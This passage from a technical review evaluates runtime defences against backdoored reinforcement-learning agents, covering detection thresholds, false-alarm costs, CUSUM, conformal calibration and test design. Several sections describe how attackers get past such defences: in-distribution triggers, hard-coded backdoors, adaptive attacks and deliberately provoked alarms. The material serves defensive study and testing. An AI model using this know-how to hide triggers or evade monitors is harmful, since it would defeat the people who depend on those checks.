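4. Add up the discounted rewards in each simulation and carry out the first action of the best one.

In the published pseudocode, the planner effectively samples short courses of action and picks the best. The paper calls this a tree search, but the results of earlier simulations don't guide later ones. The planner also keeps the highest return found for an action instead of the average, so if the simulator includes random events, it may choose an action whose high return was due to chance.

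The simulator has to start from the exact current state, supply rewards and include a plausible opponent. If the agent has a memory, the defender also has to copy it into every simulation, which may be impossible when the agent runs behind a remote interface. *Plan2Cleanse* claims that planning only a few steps ahead tolerates moderate errors in the simulator, but it doesn't test the planner with a deliberately inaccurate simulator.

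Planning only a few steps ahead also requires rewards that reveal trouble early. In the simulated races, looking more than four steps ahead added little benefit. If the only reward came at the end of the race, nearly all of these short simulations would score zero, and the planner would have no basis for choosing an action. The paper tested such sparse rewards only in the search before deployment.

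These are the results for three tasks, with recoveries calculated from the published figures:

| Task | Without the backdoor's effect | Attacked | With replanning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between humanoid bodies, win rate | 47.0% | 34.7% | 53.3% | 1.51 |
| Pong, score | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Breakout, score | 22.9 | 16.3 | 20.5 | 0.64 |

The Atari scores are low because the experimenters ended Pong after the first point and Breakout after 550 steps. In the humanoid race, the defended agent won more often than a benign one. Access to a simulator would probably help any agent, so part of this gain may be unrelated to the backdoor. Running the planner on the benign agent would measure that part.

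Replanning was less successful in the race between ant-like bodies, where the agent won 31.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% after fine-tuning with PolicyCleanse. In a simulated radio network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the benign controller's 12.1.

The planner can't respond to a trigger that the earlier search missed. The search found a trigger in 73.5% of attempts on the radio controllers that responded least readily to their triggers. In the other 26.5%, the planner would have had no dangerous region to check.

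In Atari, the search needs frames that already contain the trigger patch. It divides the screen into 49 cells and paints over one cell at a time, looking for the only cell that changes the agent's action when covered. In one test of this step, 10% of frames contained the patch. A defender who has located the patch could keep that cell painted over, but *Plan2Cleanse* doesn't compare replanning with this simpler remedy.

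Each decision in the two races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. For the Atari games, the paper gives 1,000 steps for Pong and 600 for Breakout, although its table of settings implies the reverse. It measures the delay only for the radio controller, where 50 simulated steps took 26.1 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for much of the controller's 10-millisecond to 1-second range, but too slow for the low end. If a step in the races took equally long to simulate, each decision would take about a second, which is probably too slow for a running robot.

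### How late a response can be

In Hopper, a defence that always responded one step late would do nothing against the attacks with a single triggered step, so the agent with more training would still lose two thirds of its clean score. Against two consecutive triggered steps, the defence would block only the second, and the agent would do about as well as under the one-step attack. That would still be far better than the 64 points the agent scored with no defence.

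In LavaWorld, one wrong action is fatal, so a response after the first harmful action is useless. The defender must raise the alarm before the agent acts, or hold back the chosen action until the detector has scored it. PolicyGuard can work this way, but if it detected only 75% of triggered steps, as in Pong, a quarter of attacks would succeed even if the response were instant.

Where harm builds up, the defender can wait for stronger evidence. BehaviorGuard does this with its five-step rule. Yu and colleagues found that its results were more stable against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones, and concluded that it is more reliable against persistent abnormal behaviour than against isolated deviations. If the trigger is a sequence of actions, *Plan2Cleanse* can respond earlier than either method, because it starts planning when the opponent makes a move that resembles part of a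 known trigger.

An attacker can also exploit the response to an alarm. If every alarm stops a vehicle, the attacker can stop it at will by showing the trigger, even if the backdoor never controls an action. Responses that keep the system working are less useful to the attacker. They also tend to make false alarms less disruptive, so the defender can set a more sensitive threshold.

| Response | What it needs | Delay after the alarm | Cost of a false alarm |
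|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe state within reach and sensors that the trigger can't falsify | The time it takes to reach that state | An interrupted task, or an accident if stopping is unsafe |
| Hand over to a person | Someone ready to take control, with a reliable view of the situation | The person's reaction time, which may exceed the time available | The person's time and attention |
| Switch to a simple controller | A trusted controller and a state from which it can recover | As little as one step | Worse performance until control returns, or permanently in traditional Simplex |
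| Replace the observation with RTS | Clean recordings, predictable surroundings and, for the better version, the policy's weights | None, if the prediction is ready before the agent acts | A small prediction error, or a real hazard hidden from the agent |
| Replace the action with BehaviorGuard | Clean recordings and the agent's action probabilities | None once the rule fires, but the rule waits for five abnormal steps | An unsuitable action about half the time while the alarm lasts |
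| Plan again with *Plan2Cleanse* | A trigger found in advance, an accurate simulator with rewards, and an assumed opponent | 26.1 milliseconds in the radio network, unmeasured elsewhere | Computing time, and a worse action if the simulator is wrong |

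## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

Responding to a false alarm always does some harm, and the threshold determines how often this happens. Lowering it catches more triggers but also raises more false alarms. With clean data, defenders can measure only false alarms, not missed triggers, so they usually start by deciding how many false alarms the system can tolerate.

### From a rate per step to alarms per day

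The average number of false alarms is the false-positive rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. PolicyGuard's 10.1% rate in Pong therefore produces about 20 false alarms per 200-step episode. *ORAN-DEFEND* sets its alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the residuals of clean observations, so about 1% of clean observations exceed it. At that rate, a radio controller would raise about 864 false alarms a day if it made one decision per second, and about 86,400 if it made 100.

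The share of clean episodes with at least one alarm also depends on how the alarms cluster. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 200-step episode has two false alarms on average. If the steps were independent, 87% of clean episodes would contain at least one. If the alarms came in bursts of ten, only about 18% would. This difference matters when the first alarm stops the agent or calls a person.

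Some published false-alarm rates are per step and others are per episode, so they can't be compared directly. The activation detector of Vyas and colleagues flagged 3% of clean episodes. PolicyGuard's figure is three times as large, but it is per step. If false alarms are independent across steps, a detector must flag no more than 0.015% of clean steps to keep false alarms to 3% of 200-step episodes.

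The same experiment can use both units. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors that look for any situation unlike those in training, whatever its cause. They set most alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which flags about 25 steps in a clean 500-step episode. For one detector, they used the highest score in each clean episode, so the same percentile flags about 5% of clean episodes.

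A threshold can also be too low because of the data used to set it. *ORAN-DEFEND* calculates its percentile on the same 2,048 clean states it used to estimate the safe subspace. The subspace fits those states slightly better than new ones, so the real false-alarm rate is probably a little above 1%. In an extreme case, if the defender calibrates on only eight states and keeps every direction they span, all eight have a residual of zero. The threshold would then be zero, and almost any new observation would raise an alarm.

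### When most alarms are false

The detector of Vyas and colleagues caught 92% of triggered episodes. How many of its alarms would be real depends on how often an attacker uses the trigger. These are the expected results for 100,000 episodes:

| Share of episodes with a trigger | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,200 | 2,700 | 77% | 0.3 |
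| 1 in 100 | 920 | 2,970 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 2,997 | 3% | 33 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 326 |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all episodes are clean, but true alarms become rarer as triggers do.

Tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered cases hide how many alarms would be false when triggers are rare. Vyas and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94, which fits such a test, but it would drop to about 0.06 if one episode in 1,000 were triggered. Guo and Huang sampled their test steps evenly from benign and backdoored policies. In Pong, 88% of PolicyGuard's alarms would be real if half of all steps were triggered, but only 0.7% would be real if one step in 1,000 were triggered.

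A low share of real alarms doesn't make a detector useless, because a missed trigger may cost much more than a false alarm. Let q be the fraction of episodes with a trigger, t the fraction of triggered episodes that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate per clean episode. H is the harm that an intervention averts in a triggered episode, and C is the cost of a needless intervention. The average gain per episode from responding to alarms is

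q·t·H − (1 − q)·f·C

This is positive when

H/C > ((1 − q)/q) · (f/t)

With one triggered episode in 1,000, the right side is 999 × 0.03/0.92, or about 33. Handing a car to its driver after every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if a handover in a triggered episode prevents at least 33 times as much harm as a needless handover causes. H counts only the harm the response prevents. If a crash does 100 units of harm and the driver takes over in time in half of the cases, H is at most 50.

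Since t can't exceed 1, the ratio H/C must be at least (1 − q)·f/q, however good the detector is. Here that minimum is 30, and a defender can calculate it without having seen a trigger.

The fraction q is harder to know because the attacker chooses it. The defender can instead calculate how large q must be for the detector to be worthwhile. If the averted harm is 1,000 times the loss from a needless intervention, responding to alarms is worthwhile as long as at least one episode in about 31,000 has a trigger. An attacker would probably also choose the moments when the trigger does the most damage, so H should reflect a bad case instead of an average one.

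### Choosing between two thresholds

The rule above compares using a detector with not using it. Choosing the threshold requires comparing what each further reduction in it adds. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same detector caught 80% of triggered episodes and flagged 1% of clean ones. With one triggered episode in 1,000, its break-even ratio would be 999 × 0.01/0.80, or about 12.

Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one would catch another 12% of triggered episodes and flag another 2% of clean ones. This is worthwhile only if H/C exceeds 999 × 0.02/0.12, or about 167. If the ratio is 50, both thresholds are better than ignoring the detector, but the stricter one has the larger net benefit: 3,001C over 100,000 episodes, compared with 1,603C for the looser one.

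This calculation requires detection rates at several thresholds, which a defender can estimate only from attacks they built themselves. If those attacks are easier to detect than the real one, the calculation will overestimate how well the looser thresholds work.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

The five-step rule of Yu and colleagues uses a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceed. If the steps were independent, the probability that any given five steps all exceed the threshold would be

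0.05⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

In episodes of 2,000 steps, the rule would fire by mistake in about one episode in 1,700.

But consecutive steps in a game are not independent. If each step above the threshold is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability becomes

0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.033

or 3.3%, about 100,000 times higher. The overall share of steps above the threshold is still 5%, but they now come in runs of ten on average. A 2,000-step episode has about ten such runs, and 66% of them last at least five steps, so the rule fires by mistake six or seven times per episode.

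Requiring several alarms before acting helps against brief false alarms but much less against long runs of them. A defender can find out which kind a detector produces by recording the longest run of alarms in each clean episode.

The rule also helps little if the score already combines several steps. ACTI, the best detector in the comparison by Mittag and colleagues, averages its score over the last 20 steps. Two consecutive averages share 19 of their 20 values, so the second provides almost no new evidence.

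A rule that requires three flagged steps out of five can detect more attacks than one that requires all five, but it also raises more false alarms. PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps in Pong. If the steps were independent, it would flag all of the first five triggered steps in 24% of attacks, and at least three of the five in 90%. At its false-alarm rate of 10.1% per clean step, the probability of at least three alarms in five clean steps is 0.9%, compared with 0.001% for five out of five. Both false-alarm probabilities would be higher if the steps were dependent.

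### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Counting alarms ignores how far each score is above the threshold. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up the excess instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā − k)

Aₜ is the detector's score at step t, and Ā is its average in clean play. The slack k is subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a long quiet period doesn't offset later evidence. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

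In the following run, Ā = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 3, and the trigger appears at step 5:

| Step | Score | Score minus 1.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 (trigger appears) | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 (alarm) |

The score at step 6 is the same as the harmless one at step 2. A rule that required consecutive scores above 2 would have restarted its count at step 6, but the sum kept growing.

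A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, an approximation by Siegmund gives the average number of steps to an alarm as

(e^(−2vb) + 2vb − 1)/(2v²)

where b = h + 1.166 and v is the average change in the sum per step before the limit at zero applies. In clean play, v is −k. If a trigger raises the average score by 1, v is 1 − k. With k = 0.5, this gives:

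| Threshold h | Average steps between false alarms | Average steps to detect a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 8 makes false alarms about 160 times rarer and delays detection by only ten steps. The higher threshold is worth the delay for the Breakout agent, which goes through about 24 triggered states before losing a life. In LavaWorld, detection would usually be too slow even at the lowest threshold, unless the trigger caused a much larger jump in the score.

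Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested CUSUM on agents. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates statistical features of the last ten observations and scores how unusual they are. DEXTER+C adds up these scores using CUSUM, with a target of false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. The main tests added random noise to simulated control tasks throughout each episode. At a random moment, the noise kept the same strength but became correlated over time, like the series of similar errors caused by a smudge on a camera.

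In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, DEXTER+C took 13 to 23 steps on average to detect this change in the observations. PEDM, an older detector that measures errors in predicting the next state, took 79 to 199. Episodes seem to have lasted about 200 steps, and undetected changes counted as the full length, so the largest averages mean that PEDM almost never detected the change.

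The order reversed for severe disturbances in Cartpole, such as a strong extra force. PEDM with CUSUM detected these in one to three steps, while DEXTER+C took at least 50. A detector that accumulates scores can therefore be fast if the underlying score jumps at once. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. If each raised false alarms in 1% of clean episodes, the combination would do so in up to 2%.

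DEXTER+C has no slack, which probably makes detection slower than necessary. With independent normal scores and a false-alarm rate of 1% per 200-step episode, CUSUM takes about 40 steps to detect a rise of one standard deviation without slack, and about 16 with a slack of half a standard deviation. Without slack, the sum in clean play has no tendency to return to zero, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow for its random fluctuations.

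### Conformal thresholds

Real scores are rarely independent or normal. Conformal methods set a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose a defender has 99 clean scores and a new one arrives. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. Setting the threshold at the highest of the first 99 scores therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

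In general, for n clean scores and a target rate α, the defender sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score. Its rank cannot exceed n, so a 1% target requires at least 99 scores. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds for bad detectors as well as good ones.

Steps from the same episode break this guarantee because they are not exchangeable with steps from a new episode. Suppose that 2% of clean games are unusual, and that every step in them scores higher than any step in an ordinary game. A defender records 20 games of 500 steps and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the 10,000 scores. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of the 20 games is unusual, in which case the next unusual game will raise an alarm at every step. Averaged over all possible sets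 of 20 games, the false-positive rate is about 2.1% per step, about twice the 1% target, because the 10,000 scores come from only 20 independent games.

The solution is to treat each episode as one unit, taking the highest score in each clean episode and applying the conformal rule to those maxima. The target α is then the share of clean episodes with any alarm, which is usually the more useful rate. Episodes are exchangeable if each starts afresh and neither the agent nor the environment changes between them. For a system that runs continuously, such as a radio controller, the defender could use days as the unit if one day's scores have little influence on the next day's.

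Calibrating on whole episodes takes a lot of data. For each policy, Mittag and colleagues set aside 20 clean episodes to calibrate thresholds, separate from the 30 they used to fit the detectors. With 20 episodes, the conformal threshold is the highest of the 20 maxima, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/21, or 4.8% of clean episodes. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% would require 99 calibration episodes. Mittag and colleagues also mention a detector by Prashant and colleagues (2025) that combines a learned transition model with conformal guarantees.

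Nasvytis and colleagues likewise use episode maxima for DEXTER+C, but in their published pseudocode the live sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative, while the calibration sum can keep falling. If the calibration sum falls by 10 early in a clean episode and then rises by 5, its recorded maximum is 0, but the live sum reaches 5. The live sum is never lower than the calibration sum, so false alarms may be more frequent than the target. For independent scores that vary evenly around their average, the real rate would be about 2% of clean episodes instead of 1%. This difference would not show up in their two performance measures, AUROC and detection time.

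### How many clean episodes a rate needs

A conformal guarantee is an average over many possible calibrations, and an unlucky set of episodes can produce a threshold with a much higher rate. A defender may therefore want a bound for the particular threshold in use. If the true false-positive rate per clean episode is p, the probability of seeing no alarm in n independent clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

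p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no alarms in 300 clean episodes, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 1% per episode. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean episodes without an alarm.

A few alarms during the test don't rule out a low rate, but more episodes are then necessary to confirm it:

| Alarms observed | Clean episodes needed to bound the rate at 1% |
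|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

The defender has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would make the bound too optimistic. The episodes must also be separate from those used to fit the detector.

The same reasoning applies to time in a system that runs continuously. If bursts of alarms occur independently, it takes three days of clean operation without an alarm to show that they average less than one a day. Making decisions faster doesn't shorten this, because an agent that makes 100 decisions a second is mostly measuring the same situations repeatedly.

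Yu and colleagues used 1,000 clean episodes per contest to measure BehaviorGuard's detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is based on only about ten false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If one episode in 1,000 is triggered and the detector catches 90% of these, the break-even ratio of an attack's harm to a false alarm's cost would be between 5 and 20. That range is precise enough for many decisions, and the uncertainty about how often an attacker will strike is likely to be much larger.

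### When clean scores change

A detector's scores can change during an ordinary episode. Mittag and colleagues took clean episodes and labelled everything after the first third as anomalous. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect this non-existent anomaly, because their scores changed as the episode went on. In an earlier test they describe, one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared later steps with earlier ones, but only 0.54 when they compared each step with the same point in a clean episode.

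When clean scores rise over an episode, a fixed threshold produces most of its false alarms late in the episode and can miss triggers early on. Suppose the average clean score rises steadily from 1 at the start to 3 at the end, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around that average. A threshold set at the 95th percentile of all clean scores would be about 3.25. Near the end, 31% of clean steps would exceed it, while at the start almost none would. A trigger that raised the score from 1 to 2 at the start would go undetected, although 2 is two standard deviations above the average at that point.

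ACTI avoids this by subtracting the average clean score for the same time step and dividing by the standard deviation at that step. In the example, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate at every step would catch the early trigger on 64% of steps. This adjustment raised ACTI's AUROC by only 0.009 in an intermediate test, while averaging over 20 steps raised it by 0.040. But the AUROC already compared scores from the same time step, so it probably understates the benefit for a fixed threshold. The adjustment works best when episodes follow a similar course, because otherwise the same time step can correspond to very different situations.

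Even with an AUROC of 0.958, ACTI flagged 12.8% of clean steps at a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps. This was the lowest false alarm rate of the 15 detectors. The anomalies were faults such as noisy sensors and stuck motors, so the rates for backdoor triggers could be better or worse.

Changes in the environment can also raise scores after calibration. A camera ages, traffic patterns shift or a new opponent plays differently. None of these is an attack, but each makes the recorded clean episodes a poorer guide to what is normal. CUSUM is especially sensitive to such changes because they last. The following table compares it with a threshold on single scores, using the same formula as before. Both tests start with about one false alarm in 940 steps:

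| Lasting rise in the clean score, in standard deviations | Average steps to an alarm, single scores | Average steps to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 940 |
| 0.25 | 420 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 38 |
| 1 | 52 | 10 |

CUSUM is much better if a trigger causes the rise, because these figures are then detection times, but much worse if a new camera causes it, because they are then the times between false alarms. No choice of threshold can separate an attack from a harmless change that affects the score in the same way.

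Experiments by Nasvytis and colleagues suggest that even a small change can set off a detector. Their lightest noise lowered the agent's reward by only about 1%. When this noise became correlated over time in Cartpole, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 15 to 23 steps on average. That is a success for a detector meant to notice any change, but a defender looking for triggers would count it as a false alarm. They don't report how much the correlated noise harmed the agent, so the change may not have been entirely harmless.

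A defender can reduce the problem by including expected variations in the clean episodes. Mittag and colleagues did something similar by adding small random disturbances to both the clean and the anomalous runs. But the wider the range of situations that count as normal, the more easily a trigger can go undetected.

Counting alarms over many episodes can show when the calibration no longer fits. A detector calibrated to flag 3% of clean episodes will flag about six in 200. Twenty alarms would be very unlikely by chance, so either the environment has changed or someone is using a trigger. Recalibrating on the latest observations would stop the alarms in both cases, so the defender should find the cause first.

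### Alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker who wants to halt the agent by raising alarms may not need the trigger. Any sufficiently unusual pattern can set off a detector of unfamiliar observations, even if the agent has no backdoor. The false-positive rate from clean episodes does not predict how often this will happen, because the attacker decides when to provoke an alarm.

If each needless stop costs C, an attacker who provokes ten a day costs the defender 10C a day. The attacker might also hope that the defender will raise the threshold or switch off the detector, leaving the agent exposed to the real trigger. The defender should therefore account for the cost of frequent provoked alarms when choosing a response.

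## Testing a runtime defence before relying on it

A defender can measure false alarms on the suspect agent, but to measure missed triggers they need an agent whose trigger they know. They therefore have to build backdoored agents for the same task and activate their triggers. The test should cover the response as well as the detector, because an accurate alarm can still come too late to prevent harm.

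### Six runs and what they show

The tester needs a clean policy and a backdoored policy with a known trigger, and then does the following:

1. Run the clean policy.
2. Run the backdoored policy without the trigger.
3. Run the backdoored policy with the trigger.
4. Repeat all three runs with the defence switched on, using the threshold and response planned for deployment.

| Comparison | What it shows |
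|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored policy, both without trigger or defence | Whether the backdoor stays hidden in normal use |
| Backdoored policy with and without the trigger | How much damage the attack does |
| Backdoored policy under attack, with and without the defence | How much of that damage the defence prevents |
| Backdoored policy without the trigger, with and without the defence | What the defence costs while the attacker waits |
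| Clean policy with and without the defence | What the defence costs a user whose agent has no backdoor |

Papers tend not to report how the backdoored policy performs with the defence on and no trigger present. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports returns for normal operation, an attack, and an attack with the defence, but not for the defence without an attack. Yu and colleagues include this condition in their main results but not in their tests of patch size and attack type. Those tests list the same clean score for every variant, such as 445.3 in Breakout, although separately trained agents would almost certainly differ a little. If Yu and colleagues measured the clean score once and reused it, the tests can't show whether some variants were easier to notice in normal play.

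Testing the defended agent without the trigger can change how a result is interpreted. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that repairs an agent after an attack, and compares it with projection in Breakout. The backdoored agent averaged 16.4 points under attack with no defence and 2.5 with projection. If projection had let the trigger through, the score should have stayed near 16.4, so projection itself was probably distorting the agent's observations. A run with projection but no trigger, missing here, would have settled the question.

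It is also worth showing the trigger to the clean policy, as Yuan and colleagues did. These are their average Breakout scores:

| Policy | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Clean, after SHINE | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| Backdoored | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| Backdoored, after SHINE | 25.4 | 28.6 |

The trigger patch lowered the clean policy's score by 8.0 points and the backdoored policy's by only 5.9. The patch seems to have disturbed play by itself, and the backdoor may have added little. In Pong the backdoor clearly worked, since the clean policy played about equally well with and without the patch, while the backdoored policy's score fell from 0.68 to −0.01.

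The Breakout backdoor was also poorly hidden, because the backdoored policy scored 19% less than the clean one even without the trigger. SHINE's recovery in this game would be 2.06, so retraining must have done more than undo the attack.

### Triggers to include

| Trigger | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A grey square in the corner of the screen | A faulty setup, since most methods should handle this trigger |
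| In-distribution trigger | A missing tile in Breakout | Assuming that every trigger looks unfamiliar |
| Sequence | A patch in each corner over four steps | Checking each observation separately |
| Opponent trigger | An opponent who stands still | Assuming that the trigger is false data that is safe to erase |
| Hard-coded backdoor | A harmful policy behind an if-then rule | Relying on traces in the learned network |
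| Trigger lasting one step | A patch shown once, next to lava | Waiting for several abnormal steps before acting |

The published tests cover only parts of this list. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on hard-coded backdoors but kept every trigger on until the game ended, so their results don't show how it handles a single triggered step. Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on a four-step sequence but not on a hard-coded backdoor.

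Timing matters most for the single-step trigger. If the trigger appears at random moments, many of the wrong actions will be harmless, so even a useless defence will seem to work. The tester should show it when one wrong action does the most damage.

Hard-coded backdoors are the easiest to build because they require only a normal policy, a harmful policy and a rule for switching between them. The tester can then change the trigger without training another agent. By comparison, Guo and Huang trained each agent for about 40 million steps in their test of the adversarial inception attack. However, a detector that reads activations needs to be tested on learned backdoors, because a hard-coded backdoor leaves the normal policy's network unchanged.

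### Errors that make a defence look better than it is

A threshold chosen for its results on triggered episodes will usually do worse on new ones. Suppose a detector guesses at random on 20 clean and 20 triggered episodes. If the tester tries 720 independent settings, the best will be right on about 30 of the 40 episodes by luck. Vyas and colleagues compared 720 combinations for their activation detector. These were far from independent, so luck would have helped less, but the same bias applies. The tester should set the threshold on clean data and not change it once the attacks begin.

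Another error is to put steps from one episode into both the calibration set and the test set. Neighbouring steps are so similar that the detector is partly tested on data it has already seen. *ORAN-DEFEND* splits 16,482 telemetry windows of 20 time steps each into parts of 70%, 15% and 15%. If the windows start one step apart, neighbours share 19 of their 20 time steps. The paper gives a random seed for the split, which suggests that the experimenters shuffled the windows. In that case, about 91% of the windows in a 15% part have an immediate neighbour in the 70% part. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other avoids the problem, as the experimenters did for the classifier that perfectly separated clean from triggered telemetry.

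Testing on equal numbers of clean and triggered cases inflates metrics such as the F1 score, so the tester should recalculate them for a realistic attack rate.

An AUROC alone doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold in use. For example, a detector that scores half of the triggered steps above every clean step, but can't separate the other half from clean steps, has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a detector that scores half of the clean steps below every triggered step but can't separate the other half from triggered steps. If both thresholds flag 1% of clean steps, the first detector catches about 50% of triggered steps and the second catches 2%. Guo and Huang give false-positive rates for only one of the attacks they tested. Yu and colleagues give detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate for competitive games but not for Atari.

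Results from one random seed can mislead too, because training the same backdoor twice produces two different agents. Running one agent for 1,000 episodes measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how much the score varies between agents. Yuan and colleagues repeated each experiment with three seeds, and SHINE averaged 28.6 in Breakout, with a standard deviation of 2.05. With only three results, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 23.5 to 33.7.

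The tester should also choose the triggers before fitting the defence. In its main test, *ORAN-DEFEND* planted and activated the backdoors with triggers built to lie outside the safe subspace, so the attack was designed around the defence's own assumption about where triggers lie.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Defences and their code are often public, so an attacker can design a backdoor to get past them. In Breakout, projection removed a corner-patch trigger, but Vyas and colleagues defeated the defence by using a missing tile as the trigger. In an adaptive test, the tester looks for such weaknesses before deployment by playing an attacker who has the defence's code and similar clean data, and trying to build a backdoor that evades the defence.

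Yuan and colleagues ran several adaptive tests on SHINE, all in Pong. SHINE looks for a patch that stays in one place, so they tried one that moves around the screen. They could not train an effective backdoor with it, and the patch lowered the score by 30.3% in the targeted version and 1.2% in the untargeted one. They also tried patches made of zeros or of average pixel values, because SHINE normally hides a suspected trigger by replacing it with zeros. After they changed the replacement to blurred average pixels, the repaired agents scored about 0.73 with and without the trigger, the same as against the ordinary patch. They did not test attacks on SHINE's method for finding suspicious steps, leaving these to future work.

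Guo and Huang also ran adaptive tests, and the evasive backdoor was hard to train in their contests too. A tester can avoid this difficulty by hard-coding the backdoor. For example, the tester could easily write a rule that recognizes a moving patch, then check whether SHINE can locate the patch.

Yu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports no adaptive test either, but projection failed against three of its four telemetry poisoning attacks, even though none was modified to evade the defence.

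### Querying a model and watching it run

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in some models that no feasible number of queries will reveal. Even without cryptography, a trigger can be very hard to guess. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible patterns. If a hard-coded rule responds to only one of them, trying them all at a million queries per second would take 150 million years, even for a tester who knows where the patch goes.

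An attacker must show the agent the real trigger to use the backdoor, so a runtime monitor can observe the trigger without having to guess it, and can compare the agent's response with its normal behaviour. The monitor may still fail to recognize the trigger or the response as abnormal, and it can detect the attack only after it has begun. But a backdoor that no one could find before deployment may be easy to detect when it activates, so failing to find a trigger beforehand is not a good reason to do without a monitor.

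### What SHINE gains by waiting

SHINE starts its analysis after the agent has failed:

1. Record the agent's successful and failed episodes in the environment where the attacks take place.
2. Fit the EDGE model, which PolicyGuard also builds on, to find the steps that contributed most to each failure.
3. At those steps, hide as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. Whatever remains is the suspected trigger.
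4. Retrain the agent to earn more reward in that environment, while limiting changes to its behaviour on states that don't contain the suspected trigger.

SHINE doesn't need a clean environment. Yuan and colleagues argue that users may be unable to build one, for example when it requires simulating real roads and traffic. Guo and Huang nevertheless list SHINE among the defences that need a clean environment. In their comparison, they ran it without access to the triggered episodes it is designed to analyse and used only its score for each step. PolicyGuard's higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that it is better than the complete SHINE method.

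In Pong, 20 failed and 180 successful episodes were enough to repair the agent almost as well as 100 failed and 900 successful ones. Its score under attack was 0.70 with the smaller set and 0.73 with the larger. Even the smaller set includes 20 failures, which may be acceptable in a game but not in a car. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics card, and retraining took another 5. The agent remains vulnerable during that time unless the user takes it out of service.

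SHINE could also need many more failures if the attacker rarely used the trigger. The rarest trigger in these tests appeared at 10% of steps, so nearly all failed episodes, except very short ones, would have contained it. If an agent normally failed in 5% of episodes and the attacker used the trigger in one episode in 1,000, only about 2% of failures would involve the trigger, and SHINE would have to find it among ordinary mistakes.

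A successful repair by retraining lasts. The retrained agent raises no false alarms and, in timing tests by Yu and colleagues, ran as fast as an undefended one. However, retraining requires access to the agent's weights, and adjusting the normal network would not remove a separate hard-coded policy.

Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how much retraining can lower clean performance. This limit depends on the largest change in the agent's action probabilities over all clean states, but their training procedure restricts only the average change. The user should therefore still test the retrained agent in clean play.

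A user can also combine the two approaches by having a runtime monitor limit the damage from the first attacks and record suspicious episodes, which SHINE can then search for the trigger. This would work only if the monitor's response left enough of the attack visible, since an episode it rescues early may no longer count as a failure.

### Larger robot policies

Vision-language-action models are much larger than the agents in these tests. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output a robot's movements. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations rather than to maximize a reward, so results for these models apply only partly to reinforcement learning agents.

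At least three runtime defences for such models appeared in 2026. *TMT* covers detection on unfamiliar tasks, while the other two also try to restore normal behaviour.

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Bera, which cleans the camera image. Bera looks for parts of the image that receive abnormal attention (unusual weight from the network), masks them and reconstructs the image without them. Li and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the success of attacks on several robot platforms while maintaining normal performance.

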